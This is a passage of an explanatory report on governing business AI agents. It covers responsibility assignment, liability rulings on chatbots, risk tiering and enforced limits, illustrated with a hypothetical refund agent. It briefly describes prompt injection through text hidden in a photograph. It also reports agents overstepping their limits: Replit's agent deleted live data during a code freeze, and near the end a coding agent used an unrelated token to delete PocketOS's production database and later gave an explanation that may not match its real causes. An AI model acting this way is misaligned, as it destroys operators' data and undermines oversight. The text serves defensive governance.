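| Duty | PwC Singapore's drafting system | The shop's refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the use is appropriate and answer for it | Use case owner | Head of customer service |
| Assess risks and advise on controls | Technology Risk Management Team | Finance risk manager and security lead |
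| Build, monitor and update | AI Factory | Engineering team, with monthly figures sent straight to the owner |
| Review the output | Users, before they rely on a draft | Clerks, before any payment above $50 and on a sample of the rest |
| Validate before launch | Not in the published division | A finance analyst outside both teams, with power to block |
| Audit | Not in the published division | An internal or external auditor, once a year |

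At PwC Singapore, a professional reads the AI's draft before anyone relies on it. When a shop's refund agent pays small claims by itself, a customer who receives too much money has little reason to report it, so someone at the shop has to take over the user's duty to check. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, advises having someone with appropriate experience regularly review a refund agent's exchanges with customers. The reviewer should check that decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits or amounts.

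PwC Singapore's division of responsibilities also has a weakness, because the AI Factory monitors the systems it built. PwC says the risk team supports and advises, and doesn't mention a power to block, although its broader governance framework may fill this gap. PwC gives no figures on errors, so the case shows how a company can divide the work but isn't evidence that this division prevents mistakes.

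### Responsibility along the supply chain

Companies also share responsibility with each other. IMDA's simplified value chain starts with a model developer, followed by a platform provider, a system provider or app developer, the deployer and the end user. Other companies supply tools that the agent calls. For the refund agent, the platform provider might be a cloud company that hosts the rented model.

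Suppose the agent refuses to refund a customer whose parcel never arrived. The model may have misread the message, the cloud company may have switched to a newer version overnight, or the courier's tracking tool may have returned a false delivery record. The shop may also have given the agent an outdated policy. A different party can repair each fault, and no party can see all of them. The Australian Government therefore advises organisations to document who in the chain is responsible for monitoring performance, human oversight, and handling faults and contested outcomes.

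### What the courts have decided

The customer in that example would complain to the shop, and the rulings so far mostly suggest that the shop would be held responsible. The best known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount, and Air Canada refused.

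Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

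Air Canada lost on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care. It gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and it raised a contractual defence without producing the relevant part of the contract. With test results and monitoring records, it could have argued that it had taken reasonable care, though it might still have lost.

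Later German rulings are stricter. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company whose chatbot had told a visitor that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors but have no specialist qualification. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company objected that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that its source texts contained no such claim. The court treated the chatbot as a technical tool over which the company had sufficient control. As evidence, it cited the new instruction and keyword filter that the company had used to stop the false answers after the complaint.

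Two weeks later LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly liable for false statements in the AI-generated overviews above its search results. An overview had wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court considered an overview to make new assertions instead of listing other people's, so Google could not rely on the protection search engines have. Vetrugno concludes that the principle extends beyond search to every company that lets a generative system speak to the public on its behalf. An interim injunction is weak support for so broad a conclusion, and the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

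China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in January 2026, when it dismissed a user's claim against a chatbot's developer. The chatbot had invented a university campus, insisted that it existed and promised the user ¥100,000 if the answer proved wrong. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service and require fault by the provider, so an error alone does not create liability. The court also found that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf, according to Sixth Tone.

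The Canadian and Chinese decisions share the premise that a chatbot is not a legal person. Rivers concluded from this that Air Canada could not shift the blame to its chatbot, and the Hangzhou court concluded that the chatbot could not make a binding promise. The chatbots also had different roles, since Air Canada's was answering questions about the airline's own fares, while the Chinese one was a general-purpose app describing another organization's campus. A refund agent that explains its own shop's policy is much more like Air Canada's chatbot.

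The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be moving towards strict liability (liability without fault) for chatbots on companies' own websites. The Hamm ruling fits that reading better than *Moffatt* does. DLA Piper had found no similar US decision by June 2026, but California has passed a law on AI liability, AB 316. Under the text held by the ETO AGORA database, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence that another person or company, such as its vendor, was partly at fault.

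### What a contract can transfer

In a contract, an AI vendor can take on tasks and promise to repay losses that its errors cause, guarantee a level of performance or give notice before it changes the model. The contract cannot remove the duties that the company deploying the AI has to customers and regulators, who never signed it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or provides the agent. Breaches of consumer law can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

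The shop would therefore pay first and try to recover the money from the vendor afterwards. If the vendor had capped its liability at one year's fees, or $30,000, the shop would bear at least $170,000 of a $200,000 loss. The shop also has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, because the vendor can't decide how many wrong refusals the shop's customers should put up with.

Executives disagree about who should be liable when an AI system causes significant harm. In an IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East, reported in *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026), 20% wanted the deployer and vendor to share liability proportionally, 14% wanted the vendor to be liable, and 19% wanted a regulatory framework that is not yet adequately in place. Only 21% continuously monitored third-party AI risk, and 13% required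 independent assurance or certification.

When a vendor won't reveal how its system works, IMDA advises deployers to ask for disclosures about the system's capabilities and data handling, and for features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If the answers are inadequate, the deployer can choose another product, build its own or limit how it uses the system. The shop can also add safeguards where the vendor's agent connects to its own systems, without needing the vendor to explain the model. It can test the agent on past requests, enforce the $50 limit in its own payment service and keep its own record of every payment.

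### When many people share responsibility

With so many roles and companies involved, each may assume that another is handling a problem. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about government officials. The three lines model can make this worse. In 2013, the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security, blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability. The commission also found that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the front line.

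The IBM survey that Gibson describes gives the worry some support. Although 98% of executives said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, they disagreed about who was responsible for harm from agents. The most common answer, the chief information or technology officer, came from just 17%. But these answers came from different companies, and each company could have a clear owner in a different job. Establishing whether people in the same company name the same person would require asking several of them.

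The usual remedy is to divide the work but make one person accountable for each task. AI Forum NZ's *Establish AI Governance Ownership & Responsibilities* recommends a RACI matrix, a table that shows who does each task, who answers for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. This makes shared duties less of a problem because the validator answers for the quality of the validation, the owner answers for the decision to launch, and a failure by one does not excuse the other. Houlihan suggests exercises that test whether people know how to escalate an unexpected outcome and who is accountable. The shop could test its matrix by checking whether its night staff all name the same person when asked who can stop the refund agent.

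### When an owner has no control

Naming one person creates the opposite danger, that this person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human in this position. The nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 article, Elish discussed Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish argued that the focus on the pilots' errors obscured how automation had left them with little practice for such an emergency.

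Responsibility is harder to assign in the case of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who had been watching a video, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had already found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers. Uber shared the fault because it had designed a job in which inattention was likely.

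Company executives report a milder form of the problem. In an IBM survey, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. IBM has a commercial interest in this finding. Few people fully control anything they manage, and no company that rents a model controls it completely, so these executives aren't all scapegoats. But a system owner several levels below them will probably have less control.

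Removing the owner's name would not solve this, since the blame would probably fall on whoever was nearest, perhaps a clerk. A better solution is to make the owner answer only for decisions the owner can make, such as whether to launch, what limits to set and when to stop. Vetrugno similarly argues that a board can be accountable without understanding every output, but needs the means to control the system. The law offers some protection too. Air Canada, not the employee who ran the chatbot, paid Moffatt, and the Hamm court threatened Aesthetify's managing directors with detention for future breaches.

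These protections do not stop a company from quietly dismissing an owner after a failure. The owner's best defence is the written right to refuse. If the head of customer service asks for 50 hours of checking a month, gets 10 and refuses, the register should record the refusal and the reasons for it. An executive who launches the agent anyway should sign for the residual risk and become the agent's owner.

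## How does a company decide how much control a system needs?

A company usually decides by sorting its uses of AI into risk tiers. Rechecking a sample of the refund agent's decisions takes 50 hours a month, and few companies have the staff time to do that for every system in their register. They also don't need to, because a tool that suggests titles for internal meetings can do very little harm.

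### Likelihood and severity

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. When people can put a price on the harm, the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected loss = probability of the harm × cost if it happens

Suppose the refund agent has a 1% chance each month of leaking customers' addresses and order histories, and a leak would cost the shop $1 million in fines and claims. The expected loss is $10,000 a month. The agent also makes 2,000 errors a month that cost $5 each, which adds up to the same amount. The shop can pay for the small errors out of its normal budget, but one leak could bankrupt it. The shop should therefore also assess severity separately, and require strict controls wherever it could not survive the worst outcome.

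The shop should classify each use as well as the model behind it. It might use the same rented model to write product descriptions and to pay refunds, and an editor can fix a clumsy description in five minutes. US bank regulators take a similar view in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They note that similar models can carry different risks at two banks, and that even a sound, accurate model can be high-risk if people misapply it.

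### What makes an agent riskier

IMDA lists five factors that affect how severe the harm from an agent could be and five that affect how likely that harm is. The table applies them to a version of the refund agent that pays claims of up to $50 by itself.

| Factor | What to ask | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Severity* | | |
| Domain | How much error does the work tolerate, and how much depends on it? | It handles money, so not much |
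| Sensitive data | Can the agent read personal or confidential data, and does it remember them between sessions? | It reads names, addresses and orders |
| External access | Could it leak data to outside systems or disrupt them? | It calls a payment service and a courier's tracking tool |
| Scope of action | Can it change things or only read them, and with how many tools? | It can make payments, with few tools |
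| Reversibility | Can somebody easily undo what it does? | Payments are hard to recover |
| *Likelihood* | | |
| Autonomy | Does it choose its own steps or follow a procedure? | It follows the refund policy but chooses what to look up |
| Task complexity | How many steps are there, and how much analysis does each need? | Up to dozens of steps, some with photographs to judge |
| Exposure | Does it read material from people the company has no reason to trust? | It reads messages from anyone who wants a refund |
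| Third parties | Does an outside company provide or operate it? | The model is rented, and the shop built the rest |
| System complexity | Do several agents interact or make decisions together? | No, there is only one agent |

External systems appear in both halves of the list because the agent can leak data to them and because outsiders can hide instructions in the material it reads, an attack known as *prompt injection*. A customer could write "approve this claim" in tiny print on a photograph. IMDA suggests *taint tracing*, which means following untrusted data through the system to see what it can reach. The route is short in the refund agent, where the customer's message goes to the model and the model calls the payment service.

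IMDA leaves it to companies to weight the factors and turn them into tiers. A company that averaged its scores would underrate the risk of an agent that permanently deletes customer accounts but is otherwise harmless. It is safer to let the worst severity factor set a minimum tier. IMDA also points out that some uses don't suit an agent. The shop, for example, could write an ordinary rule, without a model, that refunds every parcel the warehouse has scanned back in.

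### How Dayos sorts IT requests

Dayos, a company based in Singapore, sells a platform for agents that automate business administration, and used it to replace its own IT ticketing system. Before the launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

Password resets, access requests and status inquiries make up 60% of tickets. Dayos put these tickets in Tier 1, where the agent works without an engineer, because it judged mistakes in them to be minor and fully reversible. The agent proposes a solution, and the employee who asked for help either confirms it or pushes back until the agent gets it right. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly.

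Tier 2 covers 30% of tickets, such as changes to the chart of accounts or a failed connection between two systems. The agent checks the logs, identifies the probable cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve the fix before it is applied. Tier 3 covers the remaining 10%, including production deployments, security changes and changes to permissions, which the agent does not handle. Dayos intends to reconsider some of these once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in practice.

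Dayos assigned tiers to the agent's tasks rather than to the agent as a whole. With a single tier, the security changes would have put everything in the strictest one, and engineers would still be resetting passwords. The drawback is that each ticket must be sorted correctly, and at Dayos the agent does the sorting. If an employee describes a permissions change as a routine access request, the agent could put it in Tier 1. The company can guard against this by denying the agent the permissions needed for Tier 3 actions, so that it cannot carry them out even if it misreads the ticket.

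None of the three questions asks how likely the agent is to fail. This is sensible for a new agent, because nobody yet knows its failure rate, whereas an engineer can judge fairly well whether a change is reversible. But a reversible change can still cause permanent harm. If an attacker talks the agent into resetting an employee's password, Dayos can change the password back in a minute, but it can't recover the files the attacker copied in the meantime. Dayos reports its savings but no error rates, so the case is a good model of how to set up tiers but doesn't show that Dayos set its own in the right place.

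### How MSD chooses an approval route

MSD, the pharmaceutical company known as Merck in the United States and Canada, has 75,000 employees and uses agents for work such as preparing clinical trial protocols and reviewing document quality. It assigns each agent one of five levels of agency, based on factors such as what the agent can do, which permissions and data it has, and how closely people oversee it.

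The level determines who must approve the agent. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick, lightweight process, while those in the middle need the company's established AI impact assessment. At higher levels, a team must also take the agent to the people who review the company's overall IT architecture, with testing where appropriate. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels, so it is building software that checks an agent's actions against company policy as the agent runs. It will not enable these levels until the software is in place.

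By default, MSD also allows agents built into other companies' software to act only within that software, because the vendor has probably tested them there but not with every combination of systems at MSD. This rule limits the damage these agents can do, which is useful for a company that can't inspect each one in detail.

The level of agency is convenient to use for approval because reviewers can judge much of it from a list of permissions. It is a less reliable guide to how severe a failure could be. An agent that only drafts part of a trial protocol has little agency, but if it gets a dose wrong and the reviewer misses the error, patients may be harmed. A company that follows MSD's approach should therefore also ask about the worst possible outcome, as Dayos does.

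### Two versions of the refund agent

The shop could build an agent that drafts refund decisions for clerks to approve, or one that pays claims up to $50 and passes larger ones to the clerks. Suppose the shop has three tiers (low, medium and high) and asks Dayos's questions about both versions.

| | Drafts refunds | Pays refunds up to $50 |
|---|---|---|
| A single mistake | A clerk may catch it; if not, it can cost the price of an expensive coat | At most $50, or a customer who wrongly gets nothing |
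| A repeated mistake | Clerks may notice the pattern | The agent may repeat it thousands of times before anyone notices |
| Can somebody undo it? | Yes, until the clerk approves | A payment, rarely; a refusal, if the customer appeals |
| Can people review each case? | Yes, with enough clerks | Only larger claims and a sample of the rest |
| Tier | Medium | High |
| Main controls | Clerk's approval, monthly check of a sample | Limits per claim and per day, independent validation, 50 hours of checks a month |
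| Who approves the launch | System owner | System owner, once the validator has agreed |

The version that pays claims belongs in the higher tier, even though a single mistake costs less. If fraudsters discover on a Friday evening that the agent approves claims that tell a certain story, and they submit 2,000 false claims by Monday, the shop could lose $100,000. A daily limit on total payments, set slightly above the normal amount, would stop the agent before then.

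The drafting version belongs in the medium tier only if clerks actually review the drafts. At three minutes per draft, reviewing 100,000 drafts a month takes 5,000 hours, or about 31 full-time clerks. If the shop kept only ten, they would have just under a minute for each draft, and many would probably approve whatever the agent suggested. The shop would then have most of the risk of the paying version with only the controls of the drafting version. The classification should record how many clerks it assumes, and the owner should redo the classification if that number falls.

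A company can also move a use into a lower tier by changing the system. If the agent issued store credit that the shop could cancel within seven days, its mistakes would be much easier to undo, and the medium tier might be enough.

### How US banks weigh a model

US bank regulators classify models by *materiality*, which has two parts. *Exposure* is how much a model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio the model covers. *Purpose* is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that helps it meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier. The bank considers materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, assumptions and data quality. A bank may only need to keep a record of an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

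SR 26-2 takes this approach. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued it mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standard, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore applies to a bank's credit-scoring model but not to an agent that settles customers' card disputes, although the agent may be able to do more harm. The regulators expect each bank to choose suitable controls for such systems under its general risk management. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, announced a request for information on banks' use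 of AI, including agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

A bank, or the shop, could still apply materiality to an agent. The shop could measure its exposure as the value of the refunds the agent decides each month. But the regulators define model risk as the potential for *financial* harm from a model, so materiality measures what matters to the company's finances. A customer who wrongly loses a $40 refund hardly affects the total. A company that borrows this method needs a separate way to count harm to other people.

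### Categories fixed in EU law

EU legislators have done part of the classification for companies. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices as unacceptable, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Companies must meet detailed requirements for high-risk systems. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, they mainly have to disclose that the system is AI, and for most other systems they have no specific duties.

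A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A listed system can still be high-risk when a human makes the decision, because the deployer's duties also cover systems that only assist in decisions about people. In Dayos's tiers, by contrast, an engineer's approval is a reason to let the agent do more.

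The *provider* makes the first assessment, and national authorities supervise it. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

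The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what a deployer of a high-risk system must do:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that the input data are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if the system presents a risk;
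- keep the system's logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work;
- tell people when a listed system makes or assists in decisions about them;
- cooperate with the authorities.

Public bodies must also check that the system is in the EU's database before they use it.

Deployers do not have these duties yet. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the dates for high-risk systems from August 2026 and August 2027 to those below.

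| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the list of uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

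The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards showing companies how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management. The amended law also largely exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties for years by not making significant changes to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

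Refunds are not on the list, so the shop's agent is probably not high-risk in Europe, although it must make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI. The shop should still keep the agent in its own high tier, because legislators based the legal category on what they consider dangerous to the public, not on what could bankrupt one shop. The category can also change with the use. If the shop had bought the agent from a vendor and began using it to rate its clerks' performance, the agent would probably become high-risk, and the shop would take on the duties of a provider.

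### Thresholds for what a model could do

Companies that develop the most advanced models also classify the models themselves, because they can't foresee every use and someone might steal a model. They set *capability thresholds*, which describe abilities that would call for stronger safeguards if a model had them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have such policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026) sets four thresholds.

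A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons that might cause catastrophic damage. The planned safeguards for such models include software that blocks dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users and protection against theft. A second threshold covers models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. A third covers AI that people rely on heavily in high-stakes settings and that could commit sabotage there, so whether a model reaches it depends partly on how the model is used.

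The last threshold covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. For AI research, Anthropic's models reach it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects progress at double the previous rate, plausibly in large part because of automation.

The policy is voluntary. Anthropic distinguishes its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic has published five versions of the policy since February 2026. Frequent revision makes sense when models change this fast, but it means outsiders can't rely on a threshold staying the same.

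The shop can't use these thresholds to decide how much control its refund agent needs, because a model that can't help anyone make a weapon might still misread the refund policy.

| Approach | What people classify | Main criterion | Who decides | Result for the paying refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company tiers, as at Dayos and MSD | A use, an agent or a type of task | Possible harm, reversibility, oversight or agency | The company | High tier |
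| SR 26-2 | A quantitative model | Materiality and inherent risk | The bank | Out of scope, even at a bank |
| EU AI Act | An AI system | Intended purpose, compared with categories in law | The provider, under supervision | Probably limited risk |
| Anthropic's policy | Mainly a model | What it could do or help people do | The developer | None, since it covers only catastrophic risks |

### Errors in the risk matrix

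Many companies assign tiers with a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side, bands of severity on the other and a rating in each cell. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such a grid can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one.

Suppose the shop calls a monthly probability below 10% low and one from 10% to 50% medium. It calls a loss below $10,000 low and one from $10,000 to $100,000 medium. A medium probability with a medium loss gets a medium rating, and a low probability with a medium loss gets a low rating. A 9% chance of losing $95,000 to fraud is then a low risk, with an expected loss of $8,550. An 11% chance of losing $11,000 because of an outdated refund policy is a medium risk, with an expected loss of $1,210. The shop would give more attention to the refund policy, even though its expected loss is about one-seventh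 that of the fraud. Risks with the same rating can differ even more. A 49% chance of losing $99,000 would also be a medium risk, though its expected loss is about 40 times that of the refund policy.

Cox found that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when more severe harms tend to be less likely. This is often true of AI systems. For example, a refund agent might make small mistakes every day and leak customer data once in several years.

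One remedy is to estimate the numbers and multiply them, which works for errors that the shop can count in tests. But nobody knows the probability that a new agent will leak data, and an invented 1% is no better than the word "low". The shop can try a range, say from 0.1% to 5%, and see whether the tier changes. If it does, the shop should use the higher tier until it has better evidence. Cox also described ways to design a matrix so that no risk in the top category is smaller than one in the bottom category, though neighbouring categories can still overlap. A wrong ranking does less harm when a company has only three tiers, because it matters only if it puts a use in the wrong tier.

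### When teams understate the risk

The team that builds a system usually knows it best and fills in the risk assessment, but it also gains from a low rating, which means less paperwork and an earlier launch. It can get that rating without lying. The shop's engineers could describe their agent as one that "drafts refunds for human approval" when a clerk approves drafts 200 at a time, or split one large system into four small ones that each fall below the threshold for review. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a system whose risk is understated looks like any other low-risk system in the register.

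The shop can reduce the problem by basing tiers on facts that others can check. The payment service's settings show whether an agent can make payments and up to what amount, whereas "moderate impact" is a matter of opinion. Someone outside the team should confirm the tier and audit a few low-tier systems each year.

A stricter remedy is to put every new system in the high tier until a reviewer moves it to a lower one. At a company with hundreds of small tools, this would create a queue, and some teams would avoid it by not registering their tools. MSD's quick route for agents with little agency partly guards against this, since teams have less reason to avoid a short review.

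### When small risks add up

A company can classify every system correctly and still face a large overall risk. Suppose the shop has 40 low-tier systems, each with a 1% chance per month of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33% a month. If all 40 run on the same rented model and fail only when its supplier releases a bad update, the chance falls to 1%, but all 40 fail together. The expected number of failures is 0.4 a month in both cases. The shop could probably cope with one broken tool every few months, but if all 40 broke on the same morning, it might not have enough staff to do the work by hand.

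The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess model risk "both individually and in aggregate", with attention to models that depend on each other or share data, methods and assumptions. IMDA warns of *agent sprawl*, in which agents multiply without central management, and recommends issuing every agent's identity and permissions from one system. With a complete register of its AI systems, a shop could sort them by supplier and model, see that 40 of them depend on the same supplier or model, and arrange a substitute for the most important systems.

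The register will miss some of these connections, because two vendors may rent the same model without telling their customers. Adding a second supplier also costs money and requires separate tests. Each owner is responsible for only one system, so an executive has to be responsible for the combined risk, with the authority to refuse a new low-risk system when the company already has too many that could fail together.

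## What may an AI agent do without asking a person?

An agent can reasonably act alone where software limits the damage from its mistakes to a level the system owner has accepted. Actions that are expensive, irreversible or out of the ordinary should wait for a person's approval. But people approve requests too readily for a company to rely on their approval alone, so an agent in a high-risk tier also needs firm limits.

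### Action-space and autonomy in practice

Action-space and autonomy vary independently, so they can combine in four ways. IMDA illustrates the four combinations with a software-engineering agent, and the refund agent has an equivalent of each.

| | IMDA's coding agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small action-space, little autonomy | Lists files, but needs approval to open one | Looks up the order a clerk asks about |
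| Small action-space, much autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, but can't change anything | Investigates a claim however it likes, then drafts a recommendation |
| Large action-space, little autonomy | Browses the web and changes files, with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure | Pays up to $500, but only after a fixed checklist |
| Large action-space, much autonomy | Browses the web, then writes, tests and releases code by itself | Pays up to $500 on its own judgement |

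An agent with a lot of autonomy but a small action-space often offers a good balance of usefulness and risk. It can do most of the tedious work of an investigation, and the worst it can do is give bad advice or leak what it has read.

A *computer-use agent* operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, so its actions are harder to limit. It can do anything the logged-in account can do. The company has no short list of tools to review and must restrict the account instead.

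### Limits on access, money and surroundings

*Least privilege* is the rule that a system gets only the access its task requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and request payments, but not to change prices or delete accounts. Permissions can also expire. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes *just-in-time* access, in which a system receives a permission for one task and loses it afterwards, and *zero standing privilege*, in which it holds no credentials between tasks. The shop could give the refund agent permission to pay one claim within the next minute, so a credential stolen a day later would be useless. Busy teams will be tempted to issue a permanent key instead, because that takes less engineering.

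An agent also needs its own identity, tied to an accountable person or department. If the refund agent logged in as a clerk, the records would show that the clerk had paid every false claim, and the shop couldn't cut off the agent without locking out the clerk. IMDA also recommends recording whether an agent acted independently or for a particular user. A company would struggle to keep such records by hand because, according to Kurtz and Krawiecka, machine identities (which include automated scripts as well as agents) outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1.

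When an agent acts for somebody, its permissions should be no wider than that person's. A clerk who may approve refunds of up to $100 shouldn't be able to have the agent pay $500. While the refund agent handles a customer's request, its credential should give it access only to that customer's orders, so that an instruction hidden in a photograph couldn't make it reveal anybody else's address. This limit may be the most important one to get right, because a leak could bankrupt the shop.

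A *spending cap* limits the loss when the other measures fail. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent receives reference codes in place of salaries and bank details, so it can't leak them. However, a ceiling on the total wouldn't reveal that one employee was paid too much and another too little.

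Finally, a company can run an agent in an isolated environment, or *sandbox*, from which it can't reach live systems. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted live data during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that the company then began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because engineers must configure each new capability. A fully isolated refund agent also couldn't refund anyone, so the shop could use a sandbox only for testing.

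### Instructions and enforced limits

The shop could write "never refund more than $50" in the agent's instructions, or set the payment service to reject larger refunds. A model usually follows the instruction, but it may misread a case, lose track of the rule in a long conversation or follow a contrary instruction in a customer's message. The payment service applies the limit however persuasive the customer is. For this reason, IMDA prefers fixed checks in software to prompts, especially for higher-risk actions.

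Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* gives similar advice. Microsoft's Foundry platform lets a company place checks on the user's request, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. For an agent that handles money, the check on the tool call matters most because it comes before the action. But it covers only the tools it is applied to, so a $50 limit in the payment service is of little use if the agent can also issue gift cards.

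Fixed rules work less well when the harm depends on context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an agent can complete something the user forbade by taking a step that is allowed on its own. The refund agent might pay $45 to the same address ten times, with every payment under the limit. A daily limit per address would stop that, but not a fraudster who uses ten addresses.

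Broad rules can also block useful work. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote permission rules for categories of action. Three categories included both actions the task required and actions that went too far, so neither "always" nor "never" was right for them. But for private data, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action and nothing the task needed.

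Where nobody can write an adequate rule, a company can use a second model to check each action. The second model can distinguish sending a file to a colleague, which is routine, from posting it on a public website, which is a leak. It will sometimes be wrong, so it should supplement the fixed limits, not replace them.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's data

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It ran into a problem with a credential and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.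 It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the volume, which took nine seconds.

The agent was told not to guess, and not to run destructive commands on the code repository unless the user asked. Read literally, the second instruction didn't cover a database volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it said it had broken. This list is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match what caused its actions, though Crane treats it as a confession.

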